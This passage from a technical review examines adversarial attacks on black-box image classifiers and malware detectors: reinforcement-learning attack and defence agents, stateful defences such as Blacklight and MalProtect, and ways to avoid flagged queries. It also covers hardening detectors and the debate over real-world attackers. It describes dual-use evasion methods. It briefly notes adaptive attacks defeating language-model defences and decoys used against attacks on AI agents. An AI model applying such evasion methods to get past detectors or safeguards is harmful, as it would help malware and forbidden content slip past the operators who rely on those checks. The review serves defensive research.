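The defence encodes each picture with a network trained much like the encoder of the 2019 detector. The agent then chooses a detection radius between 0 and 1 around the last flagged query. The service answers any query within that radius with the classifier's second most likely label, and that query becomes the new centre.

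The agent chooses the radius using a summary of recent queries. The team tried to design this summary by hand from the geometry of HopSkipJumpAttack and the classifier's internal values, but agents could hardly learn from it. A learned summary worked much better. The system subtracts the new image from each of the 25 most recent flagged queries, and a neural network reduces the stack of differences to 64 numbers. The team trained this network on legitimate queries and queries from HopSkipJumpAttack, and it also worked well against BAGS. Answering one CIFAR-10 query takes about 8 milliseconds in total on an ordinary desktop processor.

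For the defence, too, the team tried several rewards. In one version, with $h$ for the radius and $z$ for the distance between the new encoding and the centre, the agent receives

$$\begin{cases} h-z & \text{for an attack query,}\\ 1-h & \text{for an honest query with a correct answer,}\\ -1 & \text{for an honest query with a wrong answer.}\end{cases}$$

With a radius of 0.4, the agent earns 0.1 for an attack query at a distance of 0.3 and 0.6 for a correctly answered customer. A radius of 0.9 changes these rewards to 0.6 and 0.1 and risks more wrong answers. Calculating the rewards requires a simulator that labels which queries are attacks, and the agent doesn't have those labels in testing.

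### Training

Both agents are small neural networks that learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of the policy gradient method. An agent plays for a while with its current policy, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely. PPO limits how far the policy can move in one update by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\,A_t\big)\Big].$$

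Here $A_t$ measures how much better action $t$ was than expected, and $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\kappa=0.2$, if a good action becomes 1.5 times as likely, the objective counts it as only 1.2 times as likely, so the agent gains nothing by raising the probability past that limit. In a contest, a few lucky episodes could otherwise push the policy a long way in a bad direction.

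For each scenario, the team tried up to 30 combinations of rewards and training settings. They kept the most successful policy fixed and trained the other side against it in the next scenario.

### The fourteen scenarios

In the first seven scenarios, the attack and defence take turns adapting. The default and tuned attacks run first without a defence, and then against one with a fixed radius that the researchers chose by experiment. The defence then learns against the default attack, the attack retrains against that defence, and the defence retrains against the new attack. In the next two scenarios, both agents learn at the same time. The last five add Blacklight and OARS.

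The table shows the success rates for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, with the mean distance from the original after 5,000 queries in brackets.

| Defence | Attack | BAGS | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Default | 5% (7.26) | 100% (0.41) |
| None | Tuned | 100% (0.49) | 100% (0.39) |
| Fixed radius | Default | 0% (15.20) | 7% (10.33) |
| Fixed radius | Tuned against it | 93% (1.77) | 85% (2.12) |
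| Learned | Default | 0% (20.00) | 0% (15.56) |
| Learned, now fixed | Retrained, with transformations | 30% (4.52) | 2% (10.69) |
| Retrained | The same attack, now fixed | 0% (18.95) | 0% (15.69) |
| Still learning | Still learning, best case for the attack | 5% (9.80) | 23% (7.55) |
| Still learning | Still learning, best case for the defence | 0% (19.85) | 1% (13.08) |
| Blacklight | Default | 0% (9.17) | 15% (7.80) |
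| Blacklight | OARS | 1% (9.46) | 50% (4.67) |
| Blacklight | Tuned against it | 98% (1.32) | 78% (2.44) |
| Retrained, but not on OARS | OARS | 0% (20.01) | 50% (5.53) |
| Retrained on OARS | OARS | 0% (20.01) | 5% (10.95) |

### What tuning gained when the sides took turns

When the model had no defence, tuning greatly improved BAGS but barely changed HopSkipJumpAttack. The default settings of BAGS were probably a poor fit for such small images, since Brunner and colleagues had developed the attack on ImageNet. After tuning, BAGS reached a distance of 1.26 within 1,000 queries, while HopSkipJumpAttack was still at 3.14. An evaluation with default settings would have wrongly ranked HopSkipJumpAttack above BAGS for an attacker with few queries.

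The fixed radius shows why Tsingenopoulos and colleagues object to testing defences with untuned attacks. It looked nearly perfect against the default attacks but failed at least 85% of the time against tuned ones. The agents could not yet use transformations, so they evaded it just by choosing different step sizes and probe lengths.

However, the success rates make this defence look weaker than it was. The tuned attacks still ended about four to five times as far from the original as they did without a defence. Their mean distances were 1.77 and 2.12, so most episodes counted as successes under the threshold of 3. At the threshold of 0.5 that researchers commonly use for hardened classifiers, most of these attacks would probably fail.

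A learned radius kept the default attacks close to their starting points, and BAGS made no measurable progress in 5,000 queries. When the attacks retrained with transformations, BAGS recovered far more than HopSkipJumpAttack, probably because the two use their labels differently. A rotation moves an image much further than HopSkipJumpAttack's tiny probes do. BAGS takes longer steps, so a slightly distorted label does less harm.

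The 30% for BAGS therefore comes partly from new tools and partly from better settings. The attack in this scenario is both adapted and self-adaptive, a combination the team considers necessary for a fair evaluation.

### Blacklight and OARS in the same simulator

The experiments used modified versions of Blacklight and OARS because the simulator never rejects a query. Blacklight instead answers a suspicious query with a label other than the attacker's target. OARS normally adjusts itself based on rejections, so here it had to treat every non-target label as a rejection. At the decision boundary, about half of the model's unaltered answers are non-target labels, so it seems OARS would register rejections constantly even with no defence in place.

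This handicap weakens the paper's claim that its tuned attacks beat OARS by a wide margin. Against Blacklight, BAGS succeeded 98% of the time when tuned and 1% with OARS. The gap was smaller for HopSkipJumpAttack, which succeeded 78% of the time when tuned and 50% with OARS. But Feng and colleagues had reached 98% with OARS on the closely related Boundary Attack, using visible rejections and up to 100,000 queries. The comparison does show that an attacker can beat a misdirecting Blacklight without seeing a rejection, which Feng and colleagues had not tested.

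There is a larger problem with the paper's claim that the learned defence outperforms Blacklight even against an attack it did not train on. With HopSkipJumpAttack and OARS on this classifier, the attack succeeded 50% of the time against both defences, and it ended slightly closer to the original image against Blacklight. The paper describes the protection in this case as similar. The learned defence reduced the success rate to 5% only after it was retrained on OARS.

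A likely reason is that OARS spaces its probes further apart than the attacks used to train the defence did, so many fell outside the radius the defence had learned. Retraining could widen that radius, but only after the operator learns of the new attack and builds it into the simulator. Until then, the operator has roughly the protection of Blacklight, and the attack that defeats it was published before the defence.

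The same result casts doubt on the 2% that HopSkipJumpAttack reached after retraining. The attack agent could also lengthen its probes, but it never found anything as effective as OARS. This may be because OARS also ends the binary search early, which the agent couldn't do, or because training stopped at a poor solution. The two attacks were also tested against slightly different versions of the defence. Whatever the cause, this agent reached 2% in a limited search, and a better attacker could do much better.

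### Learning at the same time, and the claimed equilibrium

When both agents learn at once, the theory's reduction to a single-player problem no longer applies. The team acknowledges this and reports the best result for each side separately. For HopSkipJumpAttack, these are 23% and 1%. The set-up was identical, so the difference comes from the rewards and training settings. The other rows also depend on the best of a limited number of trials, so the same caution applies to them.

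The paper's summary of this scenario is that even the strongest attacker stays at or below 23% in the worst case for the defence. That is correct for simultaneous learning on CIFAR-10, but the range across both datasets and both kinds of classifier is 1% to 36%. In other scenarios, retrained BAGS reached 30% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on MNIST, and OARS reached 50% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and 65% on the hardened one.

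Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also observe that attack success rates swing back and forth as the sides take turns and then level off, and they take this as a sign of an equilibrium. For BAGS, the rates are 5, 100, 0, 93, 0, 30 and 0%, so the swings do get smaller. But the sequence ends with the defence retraining, and they did not test for an equilibrium by retraining the attack once more to see whether the rate would rise again.

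After its last turn, the defence held retrained HopSkipJumpAttack to a 0% success rate, but the attacker could raise that to 50% by switching to OARS. If OARS counts as a permitted move, exploitability in terms of success rates is at least 25 percentage points, the attacker's 50-point gain averaged over the two players. If only changes to the agent's own settings count as moves, exploitability is unknown. A curve can also level off because both agents have stopped finding improvements, which with PPO and 30 trials may happen far from an equilibrium.

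### Hardened classifiers and MNIST

The team repeated all the experiments on adversarially trained classifiers and on MNIST. For adversarial training, they trained each classifier normally for ten passes through the data, then for ten more with added adversarial examples from a 40-step white-box attack. The table gives selected success rates, with BAGS first and HopSkipJumpAttack second in each cell.

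| Scenario | CIFAR-10, hardened | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, default attack | 4% / 100% | 3% / 73% | 2% / 30% |
| No defence, tuned attack | 100% / 100% | 78% / 74% | 51% / 34% |
| Fixed radius, default attack | 0% / 4% | 22% / 2% | 17% / 2% |
| Fixed radius, tuned attack | 81% / 86% | 29% / 61% | 22% / 25% |
| Learned defence, retrained attack | 9% / 1% | 39% / 36% | 27% / 16% |
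| Both learning, best case for the attack | 1% / 12% | 8% / 36% | 5% / 14% |
| Blacklight, OARS | 1% / 72% | 0% / 46% | 0% / 17% |
| Blacklight, tuned attack | 79% / 79% | 17% / 52% | 13% / 19% |
| Retrained defence, OARS not in training | 0% / 65% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

On CIFAR-10, hardening alone stopped no attacks by HopSkipJumpAttack or tuned BAGS. It nearly doubled HopSkipJumpAttack's final distance, from 0.41 to 0.75, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.69% to 87.76%. The paper compares hardening to a tax on the attacker, who needs more queries or must accept a larger change to the image. Hardening helped more when combined with the learned defence, cutting the success rate of retrained BAGS from 30% to 9%.

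Against OARS, the hardened CIFAR-10 classifier did worse than the ordinary one. The attack's success rate was 72% rather than 50% with Blacklight as the defence, and 65% rather than 50% with the learned defence. The first difference is too large to be sampling error over 100 episodes, and its cause is unclear. An operator can't assume that a hardened classifier and an active defence always strengthen each other.

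One entry in the table is probably a mistake. For tuned attacks against Blacklight on the hardened CIFAR-10 classifier, the paper gives BAGS and HopSkipJumpAttack the same success rate and the same mean distances (5.59, 4.04 and 2.55) at all three budgets. Two different attacks are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places three times. On the ordinary classifier, BAGS reached 2.26 after 1,000 queries and HopSkipJumpAttack 4.55, so the repeated figures look more like HopSkipJumpAttack's. Until the team corrects them, the BAGS result for this scenario is best left out.

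On MNIST, hardening cut the success rate of tuned HopSkipJumpAttack from 74% to 34%, even without an active defence. The distance threshold of 3 strongly affects these figures. A digit has only 784 pixels, so a change of that size shifts each by about 27 of 255 brightness steps, twice as much as on CIFAR-10. With no defence, attacks end at an average distance close to the threshold, between 2.5 and 3.4 in most cases, so a small improvement or setback moves many episodes across it.

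The learned defence was less convincing on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Retrained BAGS succeeded 39% of the time against it, while tuned BAGS succeeded 29% of the time against the fixed radius. A ten-point gap on 100 episodes could be chance, but the mean distance also favoured the fixed radius, at 3.44 compared with 3.14 for the learned defence. The learned defence did better against HopSkipJumpAttack, which succeeded 36% of the time against it and 61% against the fixed radius. It also stopped OARS completely, without retraining.

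Default BAGS on MNIST gave the oddest result. Its success rate rose from 3% without a defence to 22% with the fixed radius, although the mean distance also rose, from 5.26 to 5.63. Without a defence, default BAGS stalled early and gained almost nothing between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. The longer steps that BAGS takes after false answers may have kept some runs from stalling but left others worse off. This result doesn't contradict the proposition that a fixed attack does worse against an active defence, because the proposition concerns average distance. But an operator trying to minimise successful attacks would have been better off with no defence.

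### When a wrong answer is the defence

The team chose misdirection to withhold the information that OARS gets from rejections. The attacker can try to check suspicious answers, but checking has a drawback. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it for attacks on AI agents, in which the attacker uses a second model to judge which attempts have worked and the defence returns decoys. A stricter judge accepts fewer decoys but also discards more real successes. Misdirection does nothing about an attack that the detector lets through, so the defender still depends on missing few attacks.

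The main objection is that a deliberately wrong label is an error whenever the query came from an honest customer. A customer who receives "dog" for a cat may act on it. If the query were rejected instead, the customer would know that something had gone wrong and could try again or complain.

Customers who send similar pictures would suffer most. If the defence wrongly flags an honest customer's photograph, that photograph becomes the centre of the detection zone. When the customer uploads it again, its distance from the centre is zero, so any radius above zero flags it again. The defence could also flag frame after frame from a fixed camera, because each flagged frame moves the centre to the latest view. The experiment didn't test this. Its honest pictures were unrelated photographs or digits with noise added, which rarely resemble each other.

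Under those favourable conditions, the measured loss of clean accuracy was small. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 91.69% without a learned defence and never fell below 91.37% with one. On MNIST it fell from 99.37% to as low as 98.84%, so in the worst case the share of misclassified digits nearly doubled, from 0.63% to 1.16%.

Those figures come from traffic in which half of all queries were attacks. The team also measured the clean accuracy of two versions of each CIFAR-10 defence, with no attack present and no retraining. The table shows these accuracies.

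| Defence trained against | Ordinary classifier | Hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No active defence | 91.69% | 87.76% |
| Default BAGS | 90.91% | 87.02% |
| Retrained BAGS | 90.95% | 87.11% |
| Default HopSkipJumpAttack | 90.48% | 86.70% |
| Retrained HopSkipJumpAttack | 90.86% | 86.98% |

The largest loss is 1.21 percentage points. At that rate, the defence would cause about 12,000 extra wrong answers a day in a service with a million honest daily queries and no attacker. Feng and colleagues' figure of 0.2% for Blacklight would mean about 2,000 visible rejections a day in the same service.

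Tsingenopoulos and colleagues attribute the loss to the change in the rate of attacks and suggest retraining the defence for the rate an operator expects. Retraining alone may not be enough, judging by the reward formula given earlier. If a share $p$ of queries are attacks and honest customers get correct answers, the expected reward per query is

$$p\,(h-z)+(1-p)(1-h).$$

For a given $z$, this changes with the radius $h$ at a rate of $2p-1$. At $p=0.5$ the rate is zero, so the agent gets no direct reward for a wider or narrower radius. It widens the radius only if that keeps the centre close to the attack, and narrows it only to avoid wrong answers. If one query in a thousand is an attack, the rate is close to $-1$, and the agent gets the most reward by shrinking the radius to almost nothing. An operator with realistic traffic would therefore also have to give attack queries more weight,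 which means deciding how many wrong answers to honest customers are as bad as one missed attack.

Misdirection also suits some services better than others. The experiment covers only targeted attacks on classifiers with ten labels. If a service has only the labels "cat" and "dog", the second most likely label for a cat picture is always "dog", which is the answer the attacker wants.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also assumed that only one attack runs at a time. The zone has a single centre, so an attacker who alternated between two unrelated pictures might keep half of the queries outside it. They expect that their store of past queries could handle several attacks at once, but they didn't test this.

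### Training queries and independent checks

The limit of 5,000 queries applies to a test episode and excludes the queries an agent uses in training. The paper lists 25,000 to 100,000 training queries for a BAGS agent and 5,000 to 50,000 for a HopSkipJumpAttack agent. It also lists four times as many training steps for each, so the real number of queries may be higher. For an attacker with one picture to alter, training BAGS would take 5 to 20 times as many queries as the test limit allows. If the attacker had a hundred pictures, the training queries would add 250 to 1,000 per picture.

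At the prices Feng and colleagues found, 100,000 queries cost $100 to $150, so repeating the search over 30 combinations would cost $3,000 to $4,500. The comparison with OARS is uneven because OARS had no training beforehand and instead received 200 extra queries per episode to adapt itself.

Training on a live service also exposes the attacker to detection. In the simulator, the attacker can run any number of training episodes against a frozen defence without anyone checking the logs. Lee and colleagues raise a related problem with attacks that require knowing in advance where a model's adversarial examples lie. An outsider would have to learn this through many similar queries, which existing stateful defences would probably flag.

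An attacker could avoid this by training on a substitute classifier. *REPLICANT* (2026) does so for Android malware, and its learned policy then evades the real target with 78.8% of samples within twenty queries, averaged over all settings. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained and tested each agent on the same classifier, so their results don't show how well a policy for BAGS or HopSkipJumpAttack would transfer from a substitute to the target.

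No other group appears to have replicated the CIFAR-10 and MNIST results in *Adversarial Markov Games* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023), and the full paper appears to have no peer-reviewed version. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it only as a preprint, though the entry still carries the paper's first title and may be out of date. A replication would be most useful for the learned defences, whose results depend on which of many possible rewards and training settings are chosen. It could also add the attack's last turn, which the paper leaves out.

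## Malware detectors and other deployed classifiers

In the CIFAR-10 and MNIST experiments, the attacker could change any pixel by any amount, every query counted the same, and images reached the classifier exactly as sent. Deployed classifiers rarely work under these conditions, and malware detectors differ from them most. An attacker may need fewer than ten queries against a malware detector instead of thousands, and comparing queries for similarity gives much less protection. Training a detector on learned attacks protects it well, but only against the kinds of changes used in training.

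### Programs in place of pictures

A malware detector labels a program "malicious" or "harmless". The attacker has a malicious program and wants it to pass as harmless, but the program must still do its work afterwards. A picture with one altered pixel is still a picture, whereas an arbitrary change to a program file will often stop the program from running. The attacker therefore chooses from a list $M$ of changes that leave the program's behaviour intact. If $x$ is the original program and $C$ the detector, the problem is

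$$\min\ k\quad\text{subject to}\quad C\big(c_k(\cdots c_1(x))\big)=\text{harmless},\qquad c_1,\dots,c_k\in M .$$

The formula has no distance term because the altered program doesn't have to pass for the original. The attacker can therefore change a great deal, and a low $k$ only saves effort.

A malware detector converts each program into features before classifying it. In many Android detectors, these are thousands of zeros and ones, each recording whether the program contains a particular item, such as a permission request. This conversion can't be reversed. A gradient may show that switching off one feature would help the attacker, even though the program can't work without it. White-box methods from image research therefore often produce feature lists that no working program could have.

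Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the agent picks only from valid changes. In an early example, *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to alter Windows programs. Its success rate depended strongly on the collection of malware. When they retrained the detector on ransomware that had evaded it, the next attack was 33% less effective.

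### A stateful defence for malware

*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) applied stateful defences designed for images to malware detection, where they did poorly. A label-only attack that chose its changes at random succeeded more than 70% of the time on average against six detectors that had other kinds of protection but stored no queries. With earlier stateful defences added, it still succeeded more than 60% of the time in most cases. These defences look for queries that are close together, but a malware author can change many features at once without breaking the program.

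MalProtect keeps the last 10,000 queries from all customers and gives each new query six scores. The first compares the query with its nearest stored neighbour. If $a$ is the average number of features in which two programs in the training data differ, and $b$ is the number in which the query differs from that neighbour, the score is

$$S_1=\frac{a-b}{a}.$$

With $a=60$ and $b=6$, the score is 0.9, which is suspicious. An attacker can lower this score by changing features in bulk, so another score counts the features two queries share. A malicious program has to keep some features to work, and these recur throughout an attack. Two scores measure whether the query has an unusual number of features. The last two use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary programs and makes larger errors on unusual ones. A small model trained on examples of attacks and normal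 traffic combines the six scores into a decision.

Rashid and Such also tested a stronger attacker who had the detectors' training data. The table shows average success rates. The figures without a stateful defence are peaks, so they somewhat exaggerate the contrast with the three older defences.

| Programs | No stateful defence | Distance threshold | PRADA | 2019 detector | MalProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
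| Android, 2017–18 | 84% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% | 13% |
| Windows | 94% | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% | 5% |
| Android, older collection | 91% | 71.3% | 62% | 69.9% | 6% |

PRADA, a defence against people who copy models through queries, seems to perform reasonably well on Windows programs, but it also labelled many harmless programs as malware. In MalProtect, one of the autoencoder scores influenced decisions the most, and the similarity scores mattered less.

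When MalProtect detects an attack, it returns "malicious". This is misdirection with only two labels, and it works because the attacker never wants that answer. But when MalProtect flags a harmless program by mistake, it also tells the developer that the program is malicious.

An attacker who knew the whole design did little better on the two Android collections. That attack was adapted but not self-adaptive, because the researchers fixed its rules and tried several values of one setting. The test therefore doesn't show whether an attack could get past MalProtect by learning from its responses, the way OARS got past Blacklight. The researchers also altered feature lists instead of real programs. In earlier work they cite, just over 60% of programs altered under similar rules ran as expected, so some of the samples counted as successes might not work as real programs.

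### Hardening detectors with learned attacks

The other way to use a learned attack is to train the detector on it. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, did this with a model that is one component of a well-known commercial antivirus. The model's input is a report of what a program did on an isolated test machine, including the files it opened and the commands it ran, rather than the program file itself.

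A reinforcement learning agent edits these reports, using only changes that a real program could produce, until the model's label flips or the agent reaches its limit. The team then retrains the model on the edited reports and repeats the process for 15 rounds. At the end, it trains a new agent against the finished model, and the table shows how often that agent succeeded. A typical report has about 1,000 entries, so both limits are generous.

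| How the model was trained | Up to 1,000 changes | Up to 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.8% | 80.2% |
| Adversarial training with gradients | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| Training on the agent's reports | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 99% in all three cases. Gradient-based adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers, barely helped here, probably because most of the examples it generates don't correspond to any real program.

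The paper also proves that, if an attacker earns 1 for each evasion and 0 otherwise, the model resists with probability $p$ exactly when the best possible attack policy has an expected reward of $1-p$. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the expected reward is the probability of evasion. But nobody knows the best possible policy. The measured 0.0% success rate comes from an agent that the team trained, and a better one might succeed more often.

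The agent knew everything about the model, which makes the result more convincing. But the malware came from only three families, the attack and the training used the same set of changes, and the team edited the reports without rebuilding the programs. The team estimated that a full session with real programs would have taken about seven years instead of 45 hours.

*REPLICANT* tests what happens when that last condition fails. Its evidence isn't fully independent, since Tsingenopoulos is an author of this paper, the antivirus study and the Adversarial Markov Game. At each step, the REPLICANT agent chooses whether to submit the program or change it further, and if it chooses to change it, it then picks a change from the list. The agent loses 1 point for each change and each detected submission, and a success earns as many points as there are steps in an episode. It therefore learns to use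 fewer changes and queries.

The agent trains on a substitute detector and then attacks a target that returns only labels. It succeeds within twenty queries 78.8% of the time, averaged over 1,764 substitute-target pairs. The table breaks this rate down by how the substitute and target differ, and compares the learned policy with a plain transfer attack.

| Difference between substitute and target | Learned policy | Average queries | Plain transfer |
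|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Type of detector | 87.4% | 5.8 | 44.7% |
| Features | 78.8% | 7.6 | 42.5% |
| Detector, features and training period | 73.0% | 8.5 | 41.3% |

So an attacker doesn't need a close copy of the target, at least for malware. The policy can keep adjusting a program after a failure, whereas a plain transfer attack has only one chance. But much of the success comes from the list of changes, since an agent choosing at random from that list evaded detection 59.4% of the time across all pairings. The best earlier Android attack reached 65.2%, and the best earlier reinforcement learning design, which the team adapted from attacks on Windows detectors, reached about 73%.

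To harden the detectors, the team gave its agent full access to their scores and retrained seven types of detector on the results, again for 15 rounds. The agent's success rate fell to 9.9% on average. The success rate of a greedy attack, which always makes the change that lowers the score most, fell to 16.3%, though the attack still beat one type of detector 51.2% of the time. Hardening with the greedy attack instead worked much less well, leaving success rates of 35.6% for the greedy attack and 62.4% for the agent. The agent tries many combinations of changes during training, so it gives the detector a wider range of examples than the greedy attack, which keeps returning to the same few changes.

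The team then withheld half of the possible changes during hardening. Against an attacker with the same restricted list, the agent succeeded 8.7% of the time. When the attacker got the full list, its success rate rose to 91.3%. The learned defence on CIFAR-10 was similarly weak against OARS when it had not trained on that attack.

Hardened detectors also have to be updated as ordinary software changes. In a three-year test against fixed attack policies, retraining a hardened detector each month on a few hundred new programs raised the attacks' success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of learned attacks to each monthly update brought the rate back down to 0.6%, with almost the same accuracy on ordinary programs. An attacker who also retrained would probably do better than 0.6%, since agents with full access to the hardened detectors had reached 9.9%.

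### The price of a flagged query

Most research on images counts every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is wrong for security systems. If someone uploads a forbidden picture and the filter catches it, the operator may suspend the account, while a harmless upload has no consequences. They call a query flagged if the classifier gives it the label that the attacker wants to escape, whether or not a stateful defence notices anything. The attacker then wants to minimise

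$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the base price of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the much larger penalty for a flagged one.

Existing attacks make many queries that are flagged. On ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack needed 1,752 queries to reach a median distance of 10, and 953 of them were flagged. In the Boundary Attack, 84% of queries were flagged.

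Some of the attacker's flagged queries come from binary search. Suppose the attacker divides the line between a flagged and an unflagged picture into 10,000 steps. Binary search finds the boundary in about 14 queries, about half of them flagged. The attacker could instead start at the unflagged end and move one step at a time until a query is flagged, which takes only one flagged query but up to 10,000 in total. As a compromise, the attacker could move 100 steps at a time until a query is flagged, then search the last 100 steps one by one. This takes at most about 200 queries, two of them flagged.

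Flagged queries are harder to avoid when estimating direction with random probes, because about half of the probes land on the flagged side of the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore replaced HopSkipJumpAttack's probes with careful measurements of the distance to the boundary in many directions. They also modified RayS, an attack that limits the largest change to any colour value and already relies mostly on distance measurements.

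| Modified attack | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| RayS | 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer | 2.1 to 3.4 times more |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, L2 distance | 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer | 350 to 1,400 times more |

Across all the team's attacks, flagged queries fell by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Whether that is worth the extra queries depends on how much more a flagged query costs than an unflagged one. RayS originally needed 328 queries on ImageNet, 244 of them flagged. Even at the unfavourable end of both ranges, the modified version is cheaper once a flagged query costs about 1.6 times as much as an unflagged one. For HopSkipJumpAttack, the same calculation gives a break-even ratio between about 660 and 3,500, in line with the team's own estimate of roughly 1,000.

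Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that unflagged queries also use up an attacker's resources. Their example is the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day and, they say, suspends users after about 5 to 10 violations. At ten violations per account, the modified HopSkipJumpAttack's 100 flagged queries would use up 10 accounts. But by their figures it also makes about a million unflagged queries, which would take another 400 accounts if the attacker opened a new one at each daily limit. The original attack's 953 flagged queries would use up only about 95 accounts. An attacker who waited for the limit to reset instead of opening new accounts would need more than a year.

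Their method lets the attacker set how heavily a flagged query counts relative to an unflagged one. If it counts $c$ times as much, the search divides the remaining line in the ratio $1:c$, with the first part at the unflagged end, so flagged queries become rarer. With $c=1$ this is binary search, and as $c$ grows it approaches the one-step-at-a-time search. At $c=1{,}000$, the weighted total of queries was about 2.5 times as high for binary search as for their method.

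They also found a way to keep HopSkipJumpAttack's probes. The attacker moves the centre of the batch slightly away from the boundary, so that fewer probes cross to the flagged side, and gives the flagged answers more weight. The flat-boundary model used earlier for HopSkipJumpAttack shows roughly what this gains. Let $p$ be the share of flagged probes and $g$ the height of the standard normal curve at the point that cuts off a share $p$ in its tail. If the attacker subtracts the average label, the number of probes needed for a given accuracy is proportional to

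$$\frac{p(1-p)}{g^2}.$$

The table compares batches that give the same accuracy as 1,000 probes centred on the boundary. The last column assumes a penalty of 10 for each flagged query and 1 for each unflagged one.

| Share flagged | Probes needed | Flagged probes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 5,500 |
| 10% | 1,860 | 186 | 3,530 |
| 1% | 8,870 | 89 | 9,670 |

At this price, moving the centre a little cuts the cost by about a third, but moving it too far costs more than leaving it in place. Salmani and colleagues report that their full method saves up to 40% in some settings.

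Avoiding flagged labels can make an attack easier for a stateful defence to spot. A search that moves in small steps sends a long run of nearly identical images, which Blacklight is designed to detect. An attacker who faced both a penalty for flagged labels and a stateful defence would have to balance avoiding those labels against avoiding detection.

A malware detector flags every failed query, but there are few of them. REPLICANT averages 7.4 queries per program, which means at most about seven detections. Its reward penalises a detected query no more than one more change to the program. An attacker who risked losing an account could raise that penalty, and the agent would learn to submit less often.

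### Rounding, resizing and cropping

Research attacks usually send pixel values straight to the classifier, while a deployed service receives an image file and may resize, crop or compress it first. Even rounding the values to whole brightness steps makes attacks harder. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a commercial adult-content filter, which accepts only whole steps, on 200 pictures. RayS needed 172 flagged queries to reach a median change of 32 steps out of 255, and a modified version of RayS needed 79. A change of that size is visible but doesn't disguise the content. On the research classifiers, the modified version reached a median of 8 steps with 103 to 181 flagged queries. Rounding probably hid the small differences that the modified version's search relies on.

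Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter!*, found that a single processing step in front of a classifier could make leading query attacks up to seven times less effective, because the step turns many different uploads into the same picture. For example, a service that shrinks pictures by keeping every second pixel in each direction discards three-quarters of the values. Changes to those values add to the L2 distance without affecting the label. The part of a random change that falls on the remaining quarter has about half the L2 length of the whole change, so the attacker ends up with roughly twice the distance it needed.

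This protection lasts only until the attacker identifies the processing step, such as resizing. Sitawarin and colleagues did so in a few hundred queries, and an attack that took the step into account was as effective as one on the classifier without it. The feature conversion in a malware detector has a similar effect, since some changes to a program don't show up in the target's features. That is one reason REPLICANT's success rate falls when substitute and target use different features, but in this case the attacker can't restore what the features leave out.

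### The dispute over real attackers

Some researchers doubt that this research matters much outside the laboratory. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, so security teams have had little reason to prioritise the defences in research papers. Anderson also led the 2018 malware study. Raff and colleagues (2025) argue that many operators can manage the risk without a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or another control deals with it at lower cost.

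Sceptics can point to the other defences around a deployed classifier. An antivirus combines several detection methods, and a website can limit uploads, block accounts or request human review. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reports that Debenedetti and colleagues reduced flagged queries to a few hundred, but notes that this is still plenty to alert an operator. Hardening also makes detectors less reliable for ordinary users. In the REPLICANT experiments, it lowered the average F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100 in the first month.

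Ordinary changes in software did far more damage than that. Without updates, the unhardened detectors' F1 score averaged only 26.7 over three years. An operator with a limited budget would gain more from regular retraining than from preparing for an attack that may never happen. A malware author may not even need an attack to evade an outdated detector.

Automated tuning weakens the sceptics' argument about skill. Once someone has trained a policy like REPLICANT's, a user can apply it to new programs without understanding the detector. The policy also needs too few queries to trigger an alarm set to go off after hundreds of them. If the detector runs on a computer that the attacker owns, the vendor may not see the queries. A specialist still has to build the list of valid changes, and the random agent's 59.4% shows how much the attack depends on that list. But lists can be shared, and REPLICANT's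 came from earlier published work.

Fixed defences for language models have a poor record too. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that most of the twelve published defences they tested failed under adaptive evaluation.

The evidence from incidents favours the sceptics so far. Apruzzese and colleagues' cases involve simple tricks, and Raff and colleagues found only limited evidence of real attacks of the kind that researchers study. The commercial content filter and the antivirus model show that deployed classifiers can be fooled, but researchers carried out both attacks, and the team that attacked the antivirus model had full access to it. Still, the shortage of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful evasion looks to an operator like any other classifier mistake, and a company that discovers one has little reason to publish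 it. Operators who store queries could search their logs for the long series of near-duplicates that attacks on image classifiers produce, but this would miss most attacks on malware detectors, where a series may contain only four or five programs.
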